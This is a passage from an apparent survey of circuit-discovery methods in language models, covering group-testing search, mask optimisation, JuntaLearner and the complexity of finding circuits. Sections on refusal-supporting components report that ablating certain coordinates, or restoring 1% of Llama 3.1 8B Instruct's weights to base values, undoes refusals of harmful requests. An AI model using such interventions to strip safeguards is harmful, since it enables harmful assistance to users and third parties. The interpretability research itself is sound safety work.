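Sovrano and colleagues proved that CHA keeps every strong coordinate if overtopping holds and the confidence bounds are strict enough. Give each group *A* an error allowance α<sub>*A*</sub>, so that whatever the earlier results were, the group's upper bound falls below its true strength with a probability of at most α<sub>*A*</sub>. If overtopping holds for every group and the allowances add up to no more than α, then with probability at least 1 − α the search reaches every strong coordinate. The proof follows one coordinate down the tree:

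1. By the union bound, the chance that any tested group has an upper bound below its true strength is at most α. Assume from here on that this does not happen.
2. Take any strong coordinate *j*. The whole layer contains *j*, so by overtopping the layer's true strength is at least τ.
3. The layer's upper bound is at least as high as its true strength, so it is also at least τ, and the search does not discard the layer.
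4. After the split, one part contains *j*. Steps 2 and 3 apply to that part, and to each smaller group containing *j*, until *j* is alone.
5. The true strength of *j* is at least τ, so its upper bound is too, and the search adds it to the list.

This proof does not limit the number of tests. If every group tested strong, CHA would test all 3,071 groups in the tree for a layer of 1,536 coordinates, about twice the number of tests needed to test each coordinate once.

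The limit requires the separation condition from group testing, which says that a group without a strong coordinate tests below τ. With exact tests and balanced splits, the search then splits only groups that contain a strong coordinate, and each level of the tree has at most *k* of these. Only about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/*k*) levels have more than *k* groups, and the levels above them have about 2*k* groups in total. Each split leads to two tests, so the total number of tests is O(*k* log(*N*/*k*) + *k*).

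For the 38 strong coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B's arithmetic, this ideal search would take at most about 860 tests. CHA took about 1,130, so separation nearly held. CHA's total is 2.6 times the counting bound for *k* = 38. With up to 128 prompts per test, it amounts to about 145,000 queries, compared with 5.5 million for the full sweep.

### What a full error budget would take

In the experiments, CHA did not meet the theorem's condition on errors, because it allowed a 5% error for each group instead of dividing 5% among all the groups. The next table shows the effect of dividing the 5% evenly over more of Qwen2-1.5B. If a group truly flips 20% of answers, the chance of seeing no flips in 64 prompts is 0.8<sup>64</sup>, or 0.63 in a million.

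| The 5% allowance covers | Groups | Allowance per slice | Most flips in 64 at which CHA can prune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group separately | 1 | 2.5% | 6 |
| One layer | 3,071 | 8.1 in a million | 0 |
| All 28 layers | 85,988 | 0.29 in a million | Pruning impossible |

With the allowance spread over the whole model, CHA could never discard anything, because even 64 prompts without a flip would not be enough evidence. It would need 68, since 0.8<sup>68</sup> is just below 0.29 in a million. Splitting the allowance between the slices is also more cautious than necessary. CHA prunes only if both bounds are below τ, so a wrong decision requires an error in the slice with the higher true rate. Without that split, 65 prompts would be enough.

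Pruning only groups that flip no answers would still make the search slow. If a harmless group flips 1% of answers in each slice, the chance of seeing no flips in two sets of 68 prompts is about a quarter, so CHA would usually split the group and keep testing its parts. This may be why Sovrano and colleagues dropped a stricter allocation over the whole tree, which they found worked much less well.

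Using more prompts solves most of this problem. With 200 prompts per slice, CHA could prune at up to 14 flips and stay within the allowance for the whole model, so it would discard harmless groups about as readily as the original rule does. If the number of tests stayed near 1,130, the search would take about 450,000 queries, roughly three times as many as before but only 8% of the full sweep. The extra prompts would remove the error from limited sampling, but not the risk that overtopping fails.

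Researchers could also accept a weaker guarantee that keeps the chance of losing any particular strong coordinate below 5%. Each coordinate belongs to about 12 groups, from its whole layer down to itself alone, and the allowance has to cover only those groups. The search can then prune a group with up to four flips in 64. With 38 strong coordinates, it could still lose nearly two on average. The six-flip rule from the experiments limits the chance of losing a particular strong coordinate to 22%.

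A fixed number of prompts is not the only option. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results and decides whether to continue. With these, a researcher could add prompts only for groups near the threshold. To test whether a group's flip rate could be *m*, the method multiplies together a factor for each prompt:

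$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big)$$

Here *B*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, and λ<sub>*t*</sub> is a bet that the researcher sets from earlier results. The method rules out *m* once the product reaches 1 divided by the error allowance.

This flexibility requires more prompts in the simplest case. Asiaee limits the bets to between −½ and ½, so each flip-free prompt multiplies the evidence against a 20% flip rate by at most 1.1. Ruling out that rate with the allowance for the whole model would take at least 158 flip-free prompts instead of 68.

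All these calculations assume that the researcher draws prompts at random. Sovrano and colleagues instead chose prompts that were as varied as possible, so their bounds do not strictly apply to the full set of prompts.

### Comparison with exhaustive ablation

Sovrano and colleagues completed exhaustive sweeps for arithmetic in three models and for unsafe answers in two. The third model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. In the unsafe-answer task, the model receives requests for harmful help, and an automated grader decides whether each answer provides it. Each sweep used the same candidates and prompt-splitting rule as the CHA search.

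Overall, CHA found 791 of the 1,198 strong coordinates (66.0%) with 2.14% as many ablations as the sweep. Among coordinates that flip at least half of the answers in one slice, it found 129 of 133 (97.0%). These totals combine two directions with very different results.

| Task and model | Breaking right answers or stopping unsafe ones | Opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2-7B | 120 of 160 (1.96%) | 11 of 168 (1.46%) |
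| Arithmetic, Qwen2-1.5B | 38 of 38 (2.63%) | 3 of 23 (0.42%) |
| Arithmetic, GPT-J | 298 of 398 (4.06%) | 10 of 16 (0.41%) |
| Unsafe answers, Qwen2-7B | 120 of 140 (2.81%) | 0 of 8 (0.04%) |
| Unsafe answers, Qwen2-1.5B | 190 of 236 (10.27%) | 1 of 11 (0.14%) |

Adding up each direction by strength shows that the opposite direction is difficult even for fairly strong coordinates.

| Strength of the coordinate | Breaking right answers or stopping unsafe ones | Opposite direction |
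|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 436 of 632 | 11 of 159 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 209 of 219 | 6 of 55 |
| 0.5 or more | 121 of 121 | 8 of 12 |
| All | 766 of 972 (79%) | 25 of 226 (11%) |

In the first direction, CHA found all of the strongest coordinates and all but ten of the next tier. This is good evidence for the models and tasks tested, but five settings are too few to predict how often CHA would miss a strong coordinate in a new setting. GPT-J answers only 2% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so its first column covers a small and perhaps unusual set of prompts.

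Most of the misses probably come from failures of overtopping rather than from chance. CHA loses a coordinate only if ablating some group that contains it flips at most six of 64 prompts. A coordinate with a measured strength of 0.2 flips at least 13 of 64 on its own. If the sweep and the search used the same prompts, as the setup suggests, ablating the other coordinates in the group must have prevented at least seven of those flips.

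A plausible reason this happens so often in the opposite direction is that ablating hundreds of coordinates tends to damage the model's arithmetic, and a damaged model rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. Ablating a group can therefore correct almost no answers even if ablating one of its members alone would correct many. The same damage helps a group pass the test when a flip means making a right answer wrong. Sovrano and colleagues conclude that whether overtopping holds depends on the behaviour and direction. The single coordinate in layer 12 that corrected 29% of wrong answers shows that it sometimes holds for corrections too.

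### Components that hold refusals in place

For unsafe answers, the difficult direction is when ablation turns a safe answer, usually a refusal, into an unsafe one. Strong coordinates in this direction help to maintain refusals. The sweeps found eight of them in Qwen2-7B and 11 in Qwen2-1.5B, while CHA found none in the 7B model and one in the 1.5B model.

The number of tests suggests that the search failed at the whole-layer stage. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 layers with a width of 3,584 for Qwen2-7B, or about 100,000 coordinates, so 0.04% is about 40 tests. Testing each layer once takes 28 of them, so CHA must have discarded most layers on their first test, before splitting them. Ablating a whole layer's MLP output may leave a model unable to write any useful answer, and the grader marks an answer as unsafe only if it gives substantive help.

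An auditor who relied on CHA would report that no single MLP coordinate in Qwen2-7B could undo a fifth of the refusals in either slice, when eight can. An engineer trying to protect refusals from accidental damage during further training would not know which coordinates to monitor. Weaker effects also matter. CHA found 120 coordinates in Qwen2-7B by looking for the opposite effect, and ablating them one at a time could turn a combined 28.7% of the safe answers unsafe.

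The sweeps probably also undercount these components. They ablate coordinates only while the model writes its answer, so they can miss a component that detects a harmful request while the model reads it. Sovrano and colleagues also suggest that redundant mechanisms may support refusals. If so, self-repair could hide a component from any search that ablates one coordinate at a time.

Starting from small groups instead of whole layers might reduce the misses, because each test would damage the model less. With groups of 16, Qwen2-7B would need 6,272 tests to cover every coordinate once, about 6% as many as the sweep. All the reported searches started from whole layers, so how much this would help is unknown.

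### Gradients and ablation disagree about the layers

CHA's results also provide a check on gradient screening. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, Sovrano and colleagues compared the 50 coordinates that EAP-IG scored highest to the 50 strongest that CHA found and measured by exact ablation.

| Layers | Top 50 by EAP-IG | Top 50 by exact ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 42 |
| 26 and 27 | at least 37 | 4 |

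All 37 late coordinates counted for EAP-IG are in layer 27, the last layer. A researcher who verified only the top 50 EAP-IG coordinates would have missed all 42 early coordinates.

Sovrano and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between components close to the output, which influence the logits directly, and components the model needs to answer correctly. The methods also differ in that EAP-IG estimates the effect of switching between two matched prompts, while the ablation replaces a coordinate with its average and counts changed answers. Errors in the gradients could contribute too, as they did for the MLP outputs that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested in GPT-2 Large.

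A smaller shortlist would have lost many of the coordinates in Qwen2-1.5B. MechaRule found 37 coordinates with rules when the shortlist was limited to 43,000 entries, and 24 when it was limited to 25,000. If all the entries were MLP coordinates, a random shortlist of 25,000 would have kept about 22 of the 37 on average, so the EAP-IG scores were hardly better than chance at this cutoff. A limit of 80,000 entries gave 34 coordinates, so some of the variation does not come from filtering.

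## Learning which sets to patch with JuntaLearner and mask optimisation

CHA loses a strong coordinate when the others in its group hide its effect, and it cannot then rearrange its groups. Mask learning instead chooses the group by optimisation. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts all the values together until the selected set has the desired effect, such as preserving or destroying a behaviour.

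Training needs gradients, so these methods usually allow partial patching:

$$h_c = \alpha_c\, f_c(u) + (1-\alpha_c)\, c(x')$$

Here *f*<sub>*c*</sub>(*u*) is what component *c* computes from its current inputs, *c*(*x′*) is its saved counterfactual value, and α<sub>*c*</sub> is its mask value. A mask value of 1 leaves the component intact, and 0 patches it fully. After training, the researcher rounds the mask values to 0 or 1.

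Attribution patching also computes a gradient for every component in one backward pass, but only in the intact model. Mask learning computes gradients while many components are already patched, which can expose backups. If two components fully back each other up, both gradients are zero in the intact model. Once a run patches one, the other's gradient is no longer zero, so training can find the pair without testing every pair.

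### Edge Pruning and DiscoGP

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), learns a mask value for every edge. Training reduces the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model, while a penalty pushes the number of edges towards a target. With 400 name-task examples in GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning took 49 minutes, ACDC took 11 hours and EAP took 43 seconds. For circuits of the same size, the divergence was 0.22 with Edge Pruning, 0.88 with ACDC and 3.66 with EAP.

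Bhaskar and colleagues also used 32 H100 GPUs to apply it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges. A circuit of 1,041 edges evaluated logical expressions with 79% accuracy, close to the full model's 82%.

Edge Pruning tests only whether the circuit is sufficient. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, also trained on what happens when the circuit is missing. Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks for weights and edges and minimises

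$$L = L_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparse}}$$

The first term rewards circuits that reproduce the model's answers. The second rewards circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model performing at chance, and the third rewards small circuits. The two λ values set the balance among the three terms.

In a grammatical agreement task, removing DiscoGP's circuit from GPT-2 small cut accuracy to 26%, while removing ACDC's left it at 55%. In the name task, removing either circuit left accuracy at about 50%, which is chance, so this test could not distinguish the two circuits. Yu and colleagues removed weights and edges by setting them to zero, which may itself damage the model.

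### Matryoshka Attribution

Each training run of Edge Pruning or DiscoGP produces a circuit of one size, so finding circuits of ten sizes takes at least ten runs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train a single ranking for all sizes. Their method, MAttr, gives each component a score *s*<sub>*c*</sub>, starting at zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random circuit size *k* and a prompt pair.
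2. Turn the scores into mask values that add up to *k*.
3. Run the clean prompt with every component blended according to its mask value.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the metric.

The mask values are α<sub>*c*</sub> = σ(*s*<sub>*c*</sub> + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *b*<sub>*k*</sub> is whatever constant makes the total equal *k*. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for *k* = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for *k* = 2. A larger *k* raises every value without changing the order, so small circuits nest inside larger ones like Matryoshka dolls. The objective is the average loss over all sizes:

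$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{k}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x, x';\, \sigma(s + b_k))\big)\Big]$$

After one plain gradient step, the scores match a version of integrated gradients on average. Further steps let the scores respond to each other.

For neurons and other fine-grained components, Arora and colleagues used 5,000 steps. With one prompt pair per step, this takes about as much compute as 20,000 forward passes, or as patching each of the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B on 20 pairs. Training older mask methods at many sizes took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr.

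MAttr leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. But a circuit that matched the model at every size would score only 1, so most of MAttr's score comes from circuits whose logit difference far exceeds the model's. MAttr maximises the logit difference, even beyond the model's own value. On a measure that counts correct answers and gives more weight to small circuits, MAttr either beat integrated gradients or scored slightly below it, depending on the type of component.

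The same method can search for weights instead of activations. Arora and colleagues blended the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with those of its base model to find which changes make it refuse harmful requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values raised the model's score on a test of harmful answers from 2.6 to 84.0, while its score on school mathematics fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. Restoring these weights is enough to undo refusals, but other weights may also support them.

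### Multi-component causal tracing

MAttr keeps a set and patches everything else. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, do the reverse, looking for at most *S* components that have the largest joint effect when patched. Here a mask value of 1 means fully patched, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{1+\ell(m)} + \lambda_1 \sum_i m_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i(1-m_i)$$

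where ℓ(*m*) is the joint effect. The first penalty favours small sets, and the second pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. Both penalties grow during training, which stops when no more than *S* values exceed 0.5.

The next table shows results for sets containing 10% of the attention heads, on a task that measures gender stereotypes about occupations. The effect is the relative rise in the odds of a continuation that goes against the stereotype. Single ranking patches each head once and keeps the strongest ones. Greedy search adds one head at a time, and its running times cover sets of up to 40% of the heads.

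| Model (heads) | Single ranking | Greedy search | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 (72) | 0.0100, 0.2 min | 0.0103, 3.6 min | 0.0103, 0.4 min |
| GPT-2 medium (384) | 0.191, 2.8 min | 0.208, 357 min | 0.203, 1.6 min |
| GPT-2 XL (1,200) | 0.155, 29 min | – | 0.159, 3.5 min |
| Llama 3.2 1B (512) | 0.450, 10 min | – | 0.366, 1.9 min |

Mask optimisation came close to greedy search in a small fraction of the time. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, it found a set with a smaller effect than the set of the same size found by the simple ranking. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not guarantee the best solution.

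Maximising a joint effect can also find sets that tell us little about how the model normally works. For MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium, a mask covering at most 5% of them multiplied the odds of one pronoun over the other by about 68 million, compared with about 100 for the single ranking. A ratio that large probably means the patch pushed one pronoun's probability close to zero, and the intact model may not use those neurons to store a stereotype.

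### Pinning witnesses

JuntaLearner, from *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), also learns which sets to patch, but it can use witness pinning to stop later components from compensating. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the term "witness" from the philosophy of causation. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle survives without her throw, which shows that she caused the break.

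For a patched set **M** and witnesses **W** later in the model, the noising effect becomes

$$\mathrm{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

Both runs keep the witnesses at their values from the clean prompt *a*. In GPT-2 small's name task, this pinning raises the name movers' joint effect from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowers their backups' effect from 0.74 to 0.60, so the name movers have the larger effect, as expected.

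Pinning works when the backup is idle in the intact model, as Billy's rock is. If two components already carry the answer, pinning one keeps it supplying the answer, so patching the other still has little effect. A search has to patch both together to reveal this kind of redundancy.

JuntaLearner therefore combines witnesses with sets. A researcher rarely knows which components to pin, so the score averages over random choices:

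$$\mathrm{WISE} = \mathbb{E}_{p(M,W)}\big[\mathcal{S}_{M;W}(a,a')\big]$$

WISE stands for witness-integrated set effect. The set-level score 𝒮 can be the noising effect, the denoising effect or a combination of the two. The averaging follows *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the search by Gong and colleagues, the averaging does not require a known set of main components.

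### How JuntaLearner searches

Estimating WISE for every component from random sets would take too many runs in a large model. JuntaLearner instead learns which sets are worth drawing. Each candidate has an inclusion logit θ<sub>*i*</sub>, which starts at zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Take *P* prompt pairs and draw *B* sets of *k* candidates. For each set, add random Gumbel noise to every logit and keep the *k* largest totals.
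2. For each set, pin a chosen share of the later candidates as witnesses. This share can be zero.
3. Patch each set on all *P* pairs and calculate its score.
4. Use the gradient of the average score to raise the logits of candidates that would increase it.

With Gumbel noise, the chance of picking a candidate first is proportional to *e*<sup>θ</sup>. The first sets are therefore completely random, and later ones increasingly contain the favoured candidates. Choosing the *k* largest totals has no useful gradient, so JuntaLearner uses a straight-through estimator. It fully patches the chosen set in the forward pass but calculates gradients as if the choice had been gradual.

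The set size shrinks during training. Large sets can reveal joint effects, and smaller ones then help separate the members of a good set. The default sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Training moves to the next size early if the top candidates have nearly stopped changing and the gap between selected and unselected candidates is not shrinking. Otherwise, it moves on after a fixed number of steps.

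The final logits rank candidates poorly because the optimiser, Adam, rescales each candidate's updates, which removes most of the information about effect size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead sum each candidate's gradients over the whole run. Before summing, they rescale each step so that large sets do not dominate, then cap each step's contribution at three times the candidate's typical gradient.

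Suppose head A has a rescaled gradient of 0.02 in each of 60 steps, while head B has 0.01 in 59 steps and 0.90 in one. Without the limit, B would rank higher, with a total of 1.49 against A's 1.20. The limit reduces B's 0.90 to 0.03 and its total to 0.62, so A ranks higher. This guards against ranking a head highly only because of the other heads in one particular set, but it could also demote a component that matters only in rare combinations.

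### Kill, net and early recognition

To evaluate a ranking, Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures to faithfulness. Kill is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the researcher patches the top ℓ components, *C*<sub>ℓ</sub>:

$$\mathrm{Kill}(\ell) = \frac{Y(\varnothing) - Y(C_\ell)}{Y(\varnothing) - Y(C_{\text{all}})}$$

Here *Y*(*C*) is the average metric after noising the set *C*, and *C*<sub>all</sub> contains every candidate. Kill can exceed 1. In the earlier measurements on GPT-2 small, for example, ablating the 26 circuit heads did more damage than ablating all 144, which would give a kill of 1.29.

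A circuit can score well on kill by including heads that the model needs for everything. Net measures specificity by subtracting the average damage to other tasks:

$$\mathrm{Net}(\ell) = \min\{1, \mathrm{Kill}(\ell)\} - \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} \max\{0, \mathrm{Kill}_j(\ell)\}$$

where *T* is the set of other tasks. If patching a circuit removes 90% of the target behaviour and its kill on four other tasks is 0.2, 0, 0.4 and −0.3, the average damage is 0.15 and net is 0.75. The improvement on the last task does not offset the damage to the others.

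The circuit recognition score (CRS) caps each measure at 1 and averages it over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from one head to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. CRS can therefore reverse a comparison made with CPR. In one example from Qwen3-1.7B, a ranking that recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onward had a CRS of 0.76 and a CPR of 0.94. Another ranking, which recovered nothing until about 1% of the heads were included and then overshot, had a lower CRS (0.59) but a higher CPR (1.01).

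### Results on fifteen combinations

The main experiments cover GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks: the name task, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeating a sequence of words, and tracking which object is in which box. The candidates are attention heads. The table gives the mean CRS over the fifteen model-task combinations, with the worst in brackets.

| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
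|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.61 (0.38) | 0.67 (0.38) | 0.54 (0.28) |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.59 (0.32) | 0.65 (0.38) | 0.48 (0.21) |
| Exact patching, signed | 0.59 (0.31) | 0.64 (0.37) | 0.47 (0.12) |
| Exact patching, by size | 0.50 (0.22) | 0.56 (0.29) | 0.40 (0.13) |
| MAttr | 0.58 (0.42) | 0.55 (0.24) | 0.36 (−0.03) |
| EAP, signed | 0.53 (0.28) | 0.56 (0.31) | 0.45 (0.22) |
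| EAP-IG, signed | 0.48 (0.07) | 0.51 (−0.03) | 0.29 (−0.10) |

Patching each head once and ranking the signed effects did almost as well as JuntaLearner with one setting per model, with mean scores differing by at most 0.01. The comparison slightly favours JuntaLearner, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose its settings using the same kind of scores that the table reports. The tuned version benefits more, because it takes the best setting for each task and measure. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, the single setting beat every other method on all three measures when averaged over tasks.

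The signed ranking scores well partly because it puts heads that oppose the right answer last. Patching a negative name mover raises the logit difference, so including one in the circuit lowers kill. JuntaLearner's usual objective also favours leaving these heads out. A ranking can therefore score highly on every measure here and still omit components that suppress the behaviour. Finding those components would require a second search with the sign of the metric reversed.

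MAttr and JuntaLearner also do well on different measures because they patch opposite parts of the model. If two sub-circuits can each produce the answer, a circuit needs only one of them to preserve the behaviour, but a set must include parts of both to destroy it. If the behaviour instead depends on a chain of components, preserving it requires the whole chain, while destroying it requires only one component. Optimising for either objective alone can therefore miss components that contribute to the behaviour.

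On the twelve model-task combinations in MIB's public test set, JuntaLearner did better than MAttr on kill and net, while MAttr had the higher CPR and recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits. JuntaLearner's average CMD was about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for MAttr, mainly because MAttr's circuits overshot the model.

### When pinning makes the ranking worse

The table has a single setting for each model, and that setting pins no witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their training runs to estimate what each setting contributes, then divided each estimate by its uncertainty (the posterior standard deviation).

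| Change | GPT-2 small | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin all later heads: kill | −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Pin all later heads: faithfulness | −0.6 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| Pin all later heads: net | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Train only on single heads: kill | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Pinning clearly reduced faithfulness in Qwen3 and probably reduced kill. The other estimates are within one standard deviation of zero, so they only suggest a direction. However, the settings with the best net scores on all five tasks in Qwen3 used pinning.

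Pinning probably does harm because it blocks useful signals along with compensation. If the name movers in GPT-2 small are pinned to their clean values, patching an S-inhibition head can no longer change where they attend, so the head looks unimportant. When every later head is pinned, a patched head can affect the output only directly or through the MLPs.

The evidence for training on sets is also modest. Starting with large sets gave better estimated scores than training on single heads for all three models and all three measures, but the difference was never more than 0.9 standard deviations.

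### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

On Llama 3.1 8B, JuntaLearner took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching, which took seconds to minutes. Exact patching takes *N* forward passes per prompt pair, while training takes *T* × *B* × *P* forward and backward passes, where *T* is the number of steps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for training does not grow with the number of candidates.

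That is true of each step, but the researcher sets the step budget *T*, and no theorem gives the number of steps needed. The experiments used 30 to 90 steps on the smaller models and up to 150 on Llama. They did not include pools of individual neurons or output coordinates, where the savings would matter most.

The number of steps could grow with *N* when components back each other up. The pair from the start of this section, for example, has zero gradients until a run patches one of the two. A random set of 20 heads from GPT-2 small contains at least one of them about a quarter of the time, but a random set of 20 from the 43,008 coordinates of Qwen2-1.5B does so only about once in 1,075 draws. Patching the same share of the pool as in GPT-2 small would bring the chance back to about a quarter, but each set would then contain about 6,000 coordinates, enough to risk destroying the behaviour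 regardless of which ones they are.

Larger groups of backups are harder still. If any one of 11 heads were enough for a behaviour, a head's gradient would be zero unless the run had patched the other ten. About one in 400 million random sets of 20 heads from GPT-2 small contains ten or more of the 11, so training would start with no gradient. Real backups usually compensate only partly, which leaves some gradient. Training can still settle on a set that is better than similar sets but not the best overall, as appears to have happened with the mask for Llama 3.2 1B.

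Tuning also adds to the running time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried at least 24 settings for each task on Llama 3.1 8B. One run was at most seven times faster than exact patching, so trying that many settings takes at least roughly three times as long as exact patching.

A finished run also doesn't show which components it has missed. The search moves to a smaller set size when the leading candidates stop changing, which can happen even if they are the wrong ones. Repeating the search with different random seeds would reveal misses caused by chance, but every run starts from equal logits and uses the same objective, so all of them could miss the same component.

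## What can be proved about a discovered circuit

If every run of a learned search can miss the same component, agreement between runs is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. Formal verification can give firmer assurance by proving that a particular circuit matches its model for every input in a given range. Statistical tests prove less, but they work on much larger models. Complexity theory shows which circuit problems no fast method can always solve.

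### Which circuit problems are hard

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies circuit problems by how fast the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the network. It treats each neuron of a multilayer perceptron as a component. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. An NP-hard problem has no such algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, though no one has proved it.

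| Problem | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most *u* neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most *u* neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most *u* neurons that switch the output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Count the circuits of at most *u* neurons that reproduce the output | #P-complete | #P-hard |
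| Find a faithful circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Unknown |

NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are at least as hard and probably harder.

The difficulty lies in choosing a set of components that matter together. Listing the components that matter individually is easier, because the number of queries grows only linearly with *N*.

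Adolfi and colleagues proved the first result in the table by turning a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, into a network. A clique is a set of points in which every two are joined by a line, and deciding whether a graph contains a clique of *k* points is NP-hard. The network has one input neuron, one neuron for each point, one for each line, and one output neuron. A line's neuron fires only if the neurons for both its ends are present. A clique of *k* points has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 lines, and the output neuron fires only if at least that many line neurons fire.

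For *k* = 4, any 12-neuron circuit that makes the output fire consists of the input, the output, six line neurons and the four point neurons at their ends. Those four points form a clique, so a method that always found such circuits quickly would also find cliques quickly.

The search remains hard even when it is limited to small circuits. The number of sets of *u* components grows roughly as *N*<sup>*u*</sup>, so Qwen2-1.5B's 43,008 output coordinates form about 10²¹ sets of five. A better algorithm would take *f*(*u*) × *N*<sup>*c*</sup> steps, with the same exponent *c* for every circuit size, and problems that have such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). Adolfi and colleagues proved that the first three problems in the table are not FPT, even for networks with few layers, unless FPT equals a larger class called W[1]. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time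 method can even guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

### The assumptions behind the hardness results

Part of the support for FPT ≠ W[1] used to come from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which implies it. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. It held that 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some constant *c* above zero. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted ETH with an algorithm that takes about

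$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers many lower bounds that had rested on ETH by assuming FPT ≠ W[1] instead. The results for small circuits therefore still have their premise, although there is now less reason to believe it.

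A more precise bound relied on ETH and is no longer supported. ETH implied that any algorithm for finding a clique of *k* points needs an exponent that grows in proportion to *k*. The network built from a graph turns such a clique into a circuit of about *k*²/2 neurons, so finding a circuit of *u* neurons would have needed an exponent that grows at least as fast as √*u*. FPT ≠ W[1] implies only that the exponent cannot stay fixed as *u* grows. An algorithm whose exponent grew very slowly would still be much faster than trying every set, and neither FPT ≠ W[1] nor P ≠ NP is known to rule one out.

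The new 3-SAT algorithm does not itself help with circuit searches. A computer can translate the NP-complete problems in the table into logical formulas, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Existing SAT solvers are more realistic, since they often do well on practical problems despite having no good worst-case guarantee.

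### What hardness says about trained models

These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, including those built from awkward graphs, but a trained language model may be much easier to search. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence is against it, because existing methods often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. Redundancy could make it easier to find a working circuit, because there would be more of them, but it could also make it harder to decide which one explains the model.

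The results carry over to neuron-level searches in transformers, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. They matter less if a researcher can tolerate small differences between the circuit and the model, because the problems in the table require the two outputs to match exactly. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work.

The last problem in the table is easy because it requires only that a faithful circuit contain at least one neuron it cannot work without. Suppose a researcher lists all the neurons and removes them in order. The full network is faithful and the empty one is not, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. Binary search finds such a point among 43,008 components in about 16 tests. The resulting circuit needs that neuron but may also contain thousands it does not need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited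 to this easier problem, which may explain why its circuits can work and still include unnecessary parts.

A researcher can also check a small set of components for redundancy by ablating every combination of them and testing whether the output changes. This is hard for large sets, but the three name movers in GPT-2 small and their eight documented backups form only 2,047 combinations, so testing them all on 100 prompts would take about 205,000 queries. The result would be conclusive only for those 11 heads on those 100 prompts.

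### Proving faithfulness over a range of inputs

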